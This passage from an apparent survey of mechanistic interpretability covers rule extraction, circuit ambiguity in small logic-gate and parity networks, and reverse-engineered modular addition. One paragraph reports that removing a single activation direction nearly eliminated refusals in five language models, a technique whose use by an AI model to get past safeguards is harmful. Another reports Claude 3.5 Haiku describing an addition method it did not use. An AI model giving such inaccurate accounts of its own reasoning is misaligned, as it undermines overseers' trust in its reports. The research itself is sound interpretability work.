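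NeuroRule, a rule-extraction method from 2026, produced rule sets that were more accurate on shifted data than the network they came from. This is plausible because a network may learn a coincidence in its training data that a short rule leaves out. When the coincidence disappears, the network makes mistakes that the rule avoids.

As an explanation of the network, though, the rule is refuted by the same result. Wherever the rule is right and the network is wrong, they must have given different outputs. It follows that

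fidelity ≤ 1 − |accuracy of the rule − accuracy of the network|.

Suppose the rule is right on 80% of the shifted data and the network on 70%. They disagree on at least 10% of the cases, so fidelity is at most 90%, and it may be much lower. In 100 cases with two possible outputs, the rule could be right in all 30 that the network gets wrong, and wrong in 20 of the 70 that the network gets right. Fidelity would then be 50%. This is another instance of Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma, because the rule is the better classifier but leaves out whatever made the network fail on the new data.

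Equal accuracy doesn't show that a rule and a network make the same decisions. If each is right 90% of the time, they may make the same mistakes or entirely different ones, so their fidelity, the rate at which they agree, can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Separate accuracy or reward scores are therefore not enough to tell how similar the two are. A report on distribution shift should include the agreement rate on the shifted data, preferably broken down by action.

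A rule that still matches the network after many such shifts deserves some trust as a prediction of what the network will do. But fidelity, divergence, accuracy and return all depend on the network only through its outputs, so none of them could distinguish the braking networks A and B on yes-or-no signals. The parking network was trained to reach its space while staying away from walls and the other car, and the formula "always away from walls" matched its behaviour. Even so, the network may never compute its distance to a wall. If the walls were always in the same place during training, it could steer by its position in the car park alone. Moving the walls might reveal this. If the network still avoided them, it could be computing the distance or reacting to some other quantity that changes with it. To find out which, a researcher would need an interchange intervention on an activation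 that seems to carry the distance.

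## Tiny networks in which every explanation can be checked

An interchange intervention tests one guess about what information one part of a network carries. If the network has only a few hidden units, a computer can try every sub-network and every simple way of labelling the units, so researchers can check whether the shortest explanation is the right one. A popular test case is exclusive or, which people commonly write in two ways.

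### Two formulas for exclusive or

The exclusive or of two signals, a and b, is true when exactly one of them is on. The "not-both" formula is "(a or b) and not (a and b)". The "one-alone" formula is "(a and not b) or (not a and b)".

Not counting brackets, the not-both formula has 8 symbols and the one-alone formula has 9, so a search that counts symbols picks the not-both formula. Both have four literals, so a search that counts literals ranks them equally. The truth-table algorithm can return only the one-alone formula, because it writes "and" clauses joined by "or".

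The two formulas involve different steps, and each is easy to build as a network. In the sum network, one hidden unit outputs a + b and another outputs a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. The output is the first value minus twice the second. In the difference network, the hidden units output a − b and b − a, again with zero replacing any negative value, and the network adds them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses this second construction to build exclusive or from ReLU units. In both networks, an output of at least 0.5 counts as true.

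| a | b | Hidden units, sum network | Output | Hidden units, difference network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The sum network has the same hidden values when only a is on as when only b is on, so its hidden layer cannot represent "a and not b". The difference network has the same hidden values when both signals are on as when neither is, so its hidden layer cannot represent "a or b". Each formula therefore matches the steps of only one network. Counting symbols selects the not-both formula for each network, and the truth-table algorithm selects the one-alone formula for each, so either method leaves the analyst right about one network and wrong about the other.

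### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logic gates and listed the explanations that pass the usual tests. They used two strategies. In one, they found a circuit and then interpreted its units. In the other, they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for places in the network where its steps might occur.

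A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which the circuit, with the rest of the network removed, gives a different output from the whole network. Error equals 1 minus the circuit's fidelity, and a circuit with an error of 0 is perfect.

To interpret a circuit, the analyst assigns a logic gate to each unit and sets a boundary between the activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. This mapping is consistent if labeling the activation that the network computes always gives the same result as labeling the earlier activations and applying the gate to those labels. In the sum network, suppose the hidden units stand for "a or b" and "a and b", with both boundaries at 0.5, and the output gate is "first and not second". When both signals are on, the network computes 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, which is labeled 0. The hidden units are both labeled 1, and applying the gate to those labels also gives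 0.

The strategy that starts with an algorithm uses interchange intervention accuracy as its test. This is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The rule "c or p" scores 100% on braking network A and 87.5% on braking network B.

Méloux and colleagues first examined an exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of three units each. It contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also tested two candidate algorithms, and both fitted the network perfectly. The two had a total of 159 mappings onto the network, not counting any that merely covered less of the activation range than another.

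The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. To keep the search manageable, the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components, so the true number of interpretations is higher.

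When networks learned several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and did not clearly change after that. A network that learns more gates may have fewer spare units, so results from single-gate networks probably exaggerate the problem for a policy that has to handle many situations.

Imperfect training does not explain the ambiguity. Training the networks to a much smaller error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of mappings per algorithm. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

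Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They tested circuits in its last few layers, which had three units each before the single output, using the activations that the images produced there. They found 3,209 perfect circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, any of the 3,209 can complete it, so the whole network has at least that many. The ambiguity therefore also occurs with real images, although the part they searched was still tiny.

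They consider choosing the sparsest circuit but doubt that this would solve the problem, because in their experiments "simplicity or sparsity cannot single out one explanation." They also ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

### How many of these explanations conflict?

Counting the perfect circuits overstates how much the explanations disagree. The whole network is trivially a perfect circuit, and adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit produces another. Such circuits differ in how much they include, but they aren't competing explanations of what produces the network's output.

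The criterion for interpretations is also loose. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit from a second exclusive-or network. In some, one unit computes "not both", with the boundary between 0 and 1 at −0.003, while in others the same unit computes "neither", with the boundary at 0.321. Both labels are possible because the unit's activation is high when no signals are on, lower when one is on and lowest when both are on, and a label with only two values has to merge two of these levels. It is better to describe the unit's activation as falling with the number of signals that are on than to call the unit either gate.

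Interchange interventions are a much stricter test. The second network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, but only 4 of the 56 candidate formulas passed the interchange test, with 12 mappings in total. The not-both formula passed and the one-alone formula did not. So for this network, counting symbols would have led to a formula that passes, but the truth-table algorithm would not have.

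Another formula that passed, "not ((a and b) or not (a or b))", has 9 symbols. Its mappings use the same units as those of the not-both formula, but with the labels 0 and 1 reversed. The two formulas describe the same computation, so choosing the shorter one does no harm. The remaining two formulas use "a or b" twice and include a step in the second hidden layer. Logical simplification would remove the repetition, along with any record of what the second layer does.

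Some ambiguity remains after this pruning. The not-both formula fits the network in two places, because either of two units can stand for "a or b". We cannot use length to choose between them, because the formula is the same in both cases, as with the interchangeable "left" and "right" nodes discussed earlier.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each one helps people predict or control the network. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. When two explanations of why a policy acts predict different results for some intervention, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on every intervention, people can use whichever is more convenient.

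The word "smallest" is ambiguous. Hadad and colleagues built a toy network in which four definitions of a minimal circuit give different answers. Its output is the exclusive or of five units. One unit carries b, two carry a, and two carry "a xor b". Each pair of identical units cancels out, so the output is always b.

The smallest perfect circuit is the single unit that carries b. But a unit that carries a and a unit that carries "a xor b" also form a perfect circuit, and neither can be dropped. Removing any one unit from the full set of five also changes the function, so a tool that deletes one unit at a time, and stops when every further deletion would cause an error, returns all five. An exhaustive search returns only the unit that carries b.

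The exhaustive search finds the smaller circuit but misses part of the mechanism. When a is on, the output flips if one of the units that carry a is forced to zero, and the one-unit circuit does not show this.

### Thirty networks with perfect scores

Exhaustive search can also compare networks that learned the same task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry their hidden values forward. Each network had six hidden units, read six bits, and after each bit output the running parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd. A short rule gives the correct output at each step by taking the exclusive or of the previous parity and the next bit. All 30 networks were correct on all 64 possible sequences, so the rule matches every network on every six-bit input.

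The researchers then looked for the units that carry the parity from one moment to the next. They had a network read a three-bit base prefix and, separately, a three-bit donor prefix. In the base run, they replaced the values of some hidden units with those from the donor run, then had the network read three more bits. For example, the base prefix 100 has odd parity, the donor prefix 110 has even parity, and the suffix 010 contains a single 1. The final answer should be 0 without the replacement and 1 if the replaced units carry the parity.

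He and colleagues computed the success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of base, donor and suffix. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three and one had a size of four. The shortest rule is the same for all 30 networks, so it can't account for these differences.

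The networks may still all follow the same rule, with one spreading the running parity over two units and another over four. The result therefore shows that the networks store the information in different places, but not necessarily that they use different algorithms. Networks trained on modular addition, however, can differ in algorithm too. The swaps also cannot prove that the units carry only parity. A network that counted the 1s would pass the same test, because inserting the donor's count also produces the donor's parity.

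The circuit size also depends on the 90% threshold. One network's circuit shrank from four units to three during training because the best set of three units moved from just below 90% to just above it. The network answered every sequence correctly both before and after the change.

### What an experiment can establish

He and colleagues also worked out when a limited number of experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism. Suppose the true mechanism is θ, and consider all the mechanisms θ′ that would make the claim false. Each available experiment a produces results with some probability distribution, P. The information distance is

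D* = max over w of min over θ′ of [sum over a of w(a) × KL(P(a, θ) ‖ P(a, θ′))],

where w(a) is the share of trials spent on experiment a, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section. D* is the average evidence per trial against the hardest rival to rule out, given the best mix of experiments.

Suppose the analyst accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim. If D* is 0, no procedure that respects this limit can assert the true claim with a probability above α, however many trials it uses. If D* is positive, a procedure that is certain to establish the claim eventually needs at least

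ln(1/α) / D*

trials on average. He and colleagues prove that an experimenter can approach this minimum as α gets smaller, without knowing the mechanism in advance. With α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3.

If a rival that falsifies the claim gives exactly the same results in a behavioural experiment, the distance for that experiment is zero. He and colleagues built such a pair from noisy units, a recurrent network and a chain. In the recurrent network, each of four units reports the parity of the other three and is right 78% to 85% of the time. In the chain, each unit after the first copies the one before it and is right 69.7% of the time. When an experimenter sets unit 1 and reads an output two steps later, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time in both systems, whatever the other units' starting states. For the chain, this is the probability that both copies are right or both are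 wrong (0.697² + 0.303²).

The two systems differ in integrated information, which measures how much is lost when a system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. One theory of consciousness identifies this quantity with experience. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has 0. Trials that only set this input and read this output cannot establish that the recurrent network is integrated, however many are run. Reading the output after one step or three would reveal a difference, so the two systems do not behave identically in every way. But He and colleagues prove that, for any single delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same input-output probabilities and no integrated information.

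Recording one interior unit is enough to tell the two systems apart. Suppose units 1 and 3 start on and unit 4 starts off. After one step, unit 2 of the chain is on with probability 0.697, because it copies unit 1. In the recurrent network, unit 2 computes the parity of units 1, 3 and 4, which is even, so it is on with probability 0.20. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

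Recordings are not always enough to determine how reliable each unit is. In a five-unit version of the parity network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend only on the product of those two units' fidelities, where 0 means a unit guesses and 1 means it is always right. Fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 produce the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64, because both products are 0.32. Setting one of the unrecorded units by hand once during a run reveals the difference.

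### Does the ambiguity persist in larger models?

Researchers can't search a large network exhaustively, but they can search small parts of it. In one study, He and colleagues examined GPT-2 small, an early language model, and five models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random starting weights. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should prefer "Mary". The researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position, with the outputs from a prompt that repeated "Mary" instead of "John". All six models preferred the correct name at least 98.9% of the time.

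| Model | Success of best pair of heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% | Median swaps to certify the 90% claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

The figure of four heads for GPT-2 small comes from a search of its 14 most influential heads. For the other five models, the researchers checked all 10,296 pairs, and in each model exactly one pair exceeded 90%. The smallest set is therefore unique in these five models, in contrast to the results of Méloux and colleagues. It still depends on the threshold, because at 95% the models with seeds 49 and 343 need three heads instead of two. The researchers made the swaps only at the last word of the prompt, so the swaps show where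 the answer passes through at the end but not how the model worked out which name was repeated.

The last column shows how many trials it takes to establish a claim that is only just true. Near the threshold, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of trials. A common shortcut is to estimate the success rates on a batch of prompts and report any set above the threshold. With 100 prompts, this method wrongly accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. The researchers' sequential test, which keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough, made no such error in 3,600 trials.

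*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found more ambiguity in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, he selected 12 units and replaced their activations with values from a question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France", in 28 of 32 cases.

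Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 units. Often a few units were enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no unit in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. He calls this comparison exploratory because he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Other alternatives may exist outside the 12 units.

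He also found a group of units for which zeroing alone would be misleading. In a multiple-choice test about capital cities, setting 12 units to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. However, replacing the 12 units' values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model depended on the units, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

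These results suggest that the ambiguity is not limited to toy networks. But He and colleagues also show that many claims about larger models can be settled. They audited seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks. Before each audit, they recorded a claim of the form "at most k heads are enough" and predicted how many interventions they would need to check it. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range.

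One successful set proves that k heads are enough, but proving that k is the minimum is harder because every smaller set must be shown to fail. Ruling out all single heads took roughly 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. In 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the smallest working set found matched the proven lower limit, which established the exact minimum. For recalling a country's capital, the minimum was two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

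He and colleagues also certified a claim about refusals. In five models that refuse most harmful requests, they removed one direction, a fixed pattern across many activations. Refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. Someone with only a log of the models' answers might extract the rule "refuse if the request is harmful". The interventions show that refusal depends on the direction and can occur without a harmful request, but they don't show how the models compute that direction from a request's words.

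## Networks whose algorithm has been reverse-engineered

In modular addition, counting starts again from 0 when a sum reaches p, as on a clock face. With p = 12, 4 + 9 = 1. If a network adds every pair of numbers correctly, the shortest rule that fits it is "(a + b) mod p". Researchers have traced how such networks compute the answer, in more detail than for almost any other task.

### Addition by rotation

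In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on addition modulo 113. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

The network treats each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The first layer turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a point on a circle, and does the same for b. The middle layers combine these four values into the point for the sum:

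cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The output layer then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For example, if p = 12 and k = 1, each number is 30° further round the circle than the one before. To add 4 and 9, we start with their positions: 4 is at 120°, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.866, and 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(0) − (0.866)(−1) = 0.866 and a sine of (0.866)(0) + (−0.5)(−1) = 0.5. That is the point at 30°, so the answer is 1. The candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

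With p = 113 and k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer itself. The trained network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours −1.97.

The evidence for this account comes from inside the network. Nanda and colleagues identified ten combinations of hidden activations, two per frequency, that the output layer uses. For each combination, either cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance. When they kept only these ten combinations, the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell by half. When they removed only these ten, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

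This network's training history also shows that a short rule can fit a network's outputs without describing how it produces them. Early in training, the network had memorised the answers to the training pairs, so it got all of them right but did badly on the other pairs. An analyst who tested it only on those 3,800 or so training pairs would have found that "(a + b) mod 113" fits them all. The Occam bound doesn't guarantee that the rule would fit the other pairs, because training had fitted the network to exactly the pairs the analyst tested.

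Over the next 8,000 rounds of training, the loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the others, so the network's answers did not show that the rotation mechanism was gradually replacing the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues could tell because deleting the five frequencies from the network's outputs worsened its performance on the training pairs more and more. The network began to get the other pairs right only after this, as training removed what was left of the memorised solution.

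### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this procedure the clock algorithm and describe a second one, the pizza algorithm. They compared two networks trained on addition with p = 59. One had an ordinary attention mechanism, which adjusts how much each input contributes to the next layer, and the other gave both inputs constant weights. Both placed the numbers on circles, but the network with constant weights averaged the two points instead of adding the angles.

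Averaging can work because the midpoint between the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the second pair of brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 15°, and the midpoint of 4 and 9 is at 195°, on the same line but across the centre. Later layers work out which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza. This requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, whereas the clock algorithm requires multiplication.

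The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is a weakness. It shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle and is zero when they are opposite each other. The sums 3 + 9 and 4 + 10 have different answers on the twelve-hour clock, but both midpoints are at the centre. The pizza score for a candidate c is therefore

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

and a single circle gives poor results for some pairs. The network makes up for this with several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

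The two networks share the rule "(a + b) mod 59" but differ in their full scores. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation across all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. A low ratio means that the difference largely determines the score, as the pizza formula predicts. They also found that small changes to the two inputs had nearly identical effects in the pizza network (99% similarity) but not in the clock network (33%).

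A formula can fit well and still describe the wrong algorithm. With a single circle isolated, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the pizza network's scores. That might have looked like success if nobody had tried the pizza formula, which explained 99%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same problem with artificial data, where each algorithm's formulas explain 81% of the variance in data generated by the other.

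### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. For example, 4 + 9 leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases, so the sum modulo 12 is 1, the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders.

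Waves can sort numbers into loose groups even for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors to divide by. A unit with frequency 2 completes two cycles over the 59 numbers, so if it responds most strongly to 0, it responds almost as strongly to 29 and 30. A strong response therefore places the answer in a group containing 0, 29, 30 and a few others. Units with other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the output layer picks the number that best fits all the groups.

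McCracken and colleagues also prove that a few random frequencies are enough. With m frequencies, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the number at which counting starts again. For a lead of a tenth of the maximum score and a probability of 90%, five frequencies are enough for n = 59, six for n = 113 and thirteen for n = 1,000,000.

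Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute that the clock algorithm occurs in practice. They model each first-layer unit as the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. If the two waves peak at the same number, the activations of a group of units form a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the peaks are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case can produce the circle that the clock algorithm needs.

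Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found a disc. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, just as in the pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, units in the two designs also had almost the same pattern of peaks. A design that receives the two numbers side by side formed a torus instead. They count it as part of the same family because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc.

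This is good evidence against the original description of the clock network's first layer, but the published clock network's final scores still depend much less on a − b than the pizza network's do. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 on the same measure for networks with p = 31, even further from the pizza network's value. These values don't prove that the networks use the clock algorithm, because a torus network also shows no dependence on a − b.

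Whether there is one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. The description "represent the numbers as waves at a few frequencies and find the answer on which they agree" fits all of these networks, but "average the two points" fits only some. Three other papers from 2026 support the general description. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* found that every hidden unit in a two-layer network settled on one frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes the last step as a majority vote, in which each unit is biased by its own frequency and phase and the biases cancel. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* found the trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

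The choice of language matters for describing a network's internals as well as its outputs. For modular multiplication, earlier researchers had found waves of all frequencies and no clear algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which they had arranged the numbers. With p = 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 5 is the fifth power and 6 is the third. Multiplying 5 by 6 then becomes adding their exponents, which gives 8, or 2 after wrapping round at 6. The second power is 2, which is also the remainder when 30 is divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few frequencies describe the network, and it turns out to multiply by adding exponents, a method that cannot be read off the rule "(a × b) mod p".

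### Two accounts of combining shuffles

A permutation is a reordering, such as a shuffle of five cards. There are 120 such shuffles, and doing shuffle y and then shuffle x has the same effect as a single shuffle, written xy. A very short rule again fits a network that identifies xy for any x and y. But two research teams that studied the same type of network on this task described different mechanisms, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call mutually inconsistent.

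*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, argues that the network multiplies matrices. Each shuffle can be represented by a matrix, a table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. To score a candidate answer z, the network takes the matrix for xy combined with the reverse of z and adds up the numbers on its diagonal. If the matrices record where each card goes, this total is the number of cards that xy and z put in the same place, which is 5 for the right answer and 3 for an answer with two cards swapped. The networks use more compact matrices, but the principle is the same.

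Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, argue that each unit instead tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to a certain set, such as all shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1. (Sets of this kind are called cosets.) Suppose y moves that card to position m, and x moves the card in position n to position 1. The combined shuffle moves the card from 5 to 1 exactly when m = n. A unit can test this by adding one number for x and one for y:

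| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of x if n is this position | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution of y if m is this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero only when m = n. A ReLU unit also outputs zero for negative sums, so a second unit with all the signs reversed is needed to cover those cases. Both units output zero only if the card ends up in position 1. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together their results identify the shuffle.

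Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that both teams had described individual units correctly, since every network they examined had both properties, but that neither account fully explained how the units work together. Both accounts left out a small set of vectors that the compact matrices only rearrange. For four cards, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five cards, five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

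In their account, the network has a unit for each ordered pair of vectors, b and b′, and the units' combined score for z is

−(sum over b and b′ of [b · ρ(g)b′] × ReLU[a · (b − b′)]), where g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹.

Here a is a fixed vector, ρ(g) is the matrix for the shuffle g, and x⁻¹ is the reverse of x. If z is the right answer, g leaves every card in place.

With five cards, one can check that the right answer gets the highest score. At a suitable scale, the dot product of a vector in the set with itself is 0.8, and with any other it is −0.2. The score then simplifies to a constant minus a penalty, which is the sum of ReLU[a · (ρ(g)b − b)] over the five vectors b. For the right answer, g does nothing, so the penalty is zero. Suppose the dot products of a with the five vectors are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, as in the table above. The constant is then 8, and so is the right answer's score. If g swaps the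 vectors with values 4 and 2, the penalty is 2 and the score is 6. If it swaps those with values 4 and −4, the penalty is 8 and the score is 0.

Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. Using their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and on average the proof took about a third as long as trying every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of the networks, and the new one gave none for about half. Many of that half did not match the new explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no unit. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

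They also caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with causal experiments, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that the account could not describe, the results still favored it. Passing these experiments therefore did little to confirm the account, although failing them could have refuted it.

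The new account also explains the earlier puzzle of why networks learn one compact representation for five cards much more often than another that uses matrices of the same size. The more common one needs at least 25 units, and the other needs at least 100. So simplicity does predict which one networks tend to learn, when it is measured by the number of units a mechanism needs and not by the length of the rule for the outputs.

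### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and works like a memorised table whose entry for that pair is 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

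When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method gives the right answer for any two numbers, but it does not match the two paths the model used. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore fail in the same way as an extracted rule, by fitting the outputs but misdescribing the computation.

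Lindsey and colleagues traced the paths in a substitute network that approximates the original, and they report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) found that several openly available models do arithmetic using a small share of their units, each of which follows a simple heuristic. One unit might become active when the result lies in a certain range, and another when one of the numbers fits a certain pattern. Each active unit makes the matching answers more likely. No single unit is reliable, but together they usually favour the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor pure memorisation.

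Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a different account of models of similar size in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that combines a straight line with circles, and they argue that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm. The two accounts may overlap. A unit that responds to every result ending in 5 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but its response repeats every ten numbers, so it could also be part of a wave. Researchers could try to distinguish the accounts by shifting the helix representation of one number by 3 and checking whether the answer rises by 3 for all kinds of sums. There would be no reason to expect such regularity from a loose collection of heuristics.

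### A force law fitted to a network's outputs

In arithmetic, the short rule is at least correct about the outputs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a case in which success at one task suggests a rule that fails at a closely related one. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the positions of planets very accurately. All of the orbits obeyed Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is

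F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Anyone looking for a compact law behind the predicted orbits would arrive at this one.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to output the forces on the planets, and applied symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit a set of numbers. The search returned a different formula for each sample of simulated systems, and none of them was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance and one of the masses, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search did recover Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true state of each system.

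The formulas are short, but they change with the sample, as a real law inside the network should not, so none of them should be read as the law of gravity the network uses. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on task-specific heuristics. Newton's law fits the orbits, but it does not explain how the network works either, because a network that computed positions from forces should have been able to learn to report those forces easily.

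That last step is open to doubt. The network might contain something like a force in a form that brief further training did not bring out. Or it might predict positions from the geometry of ellipses, as Kepler did before Newton, without using forces. The experiment tests how well the network's learning transfers to a new question. Finding out how the network computes the orbits would require intervening on its activations.

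### Whether a short rule is true at a higher level

A defender of short rules can reply that "(a + b) mod p" was never meant to describe angles. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and what steps it takes to produce the output. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. Marr's example was a cash register. The fact that it adds prices belongs to the computational level. Whether it carries digits in decimal or works in another notation belongs to the algorithmic level, and whether it uses gears or electronics belongs to the implementation level.

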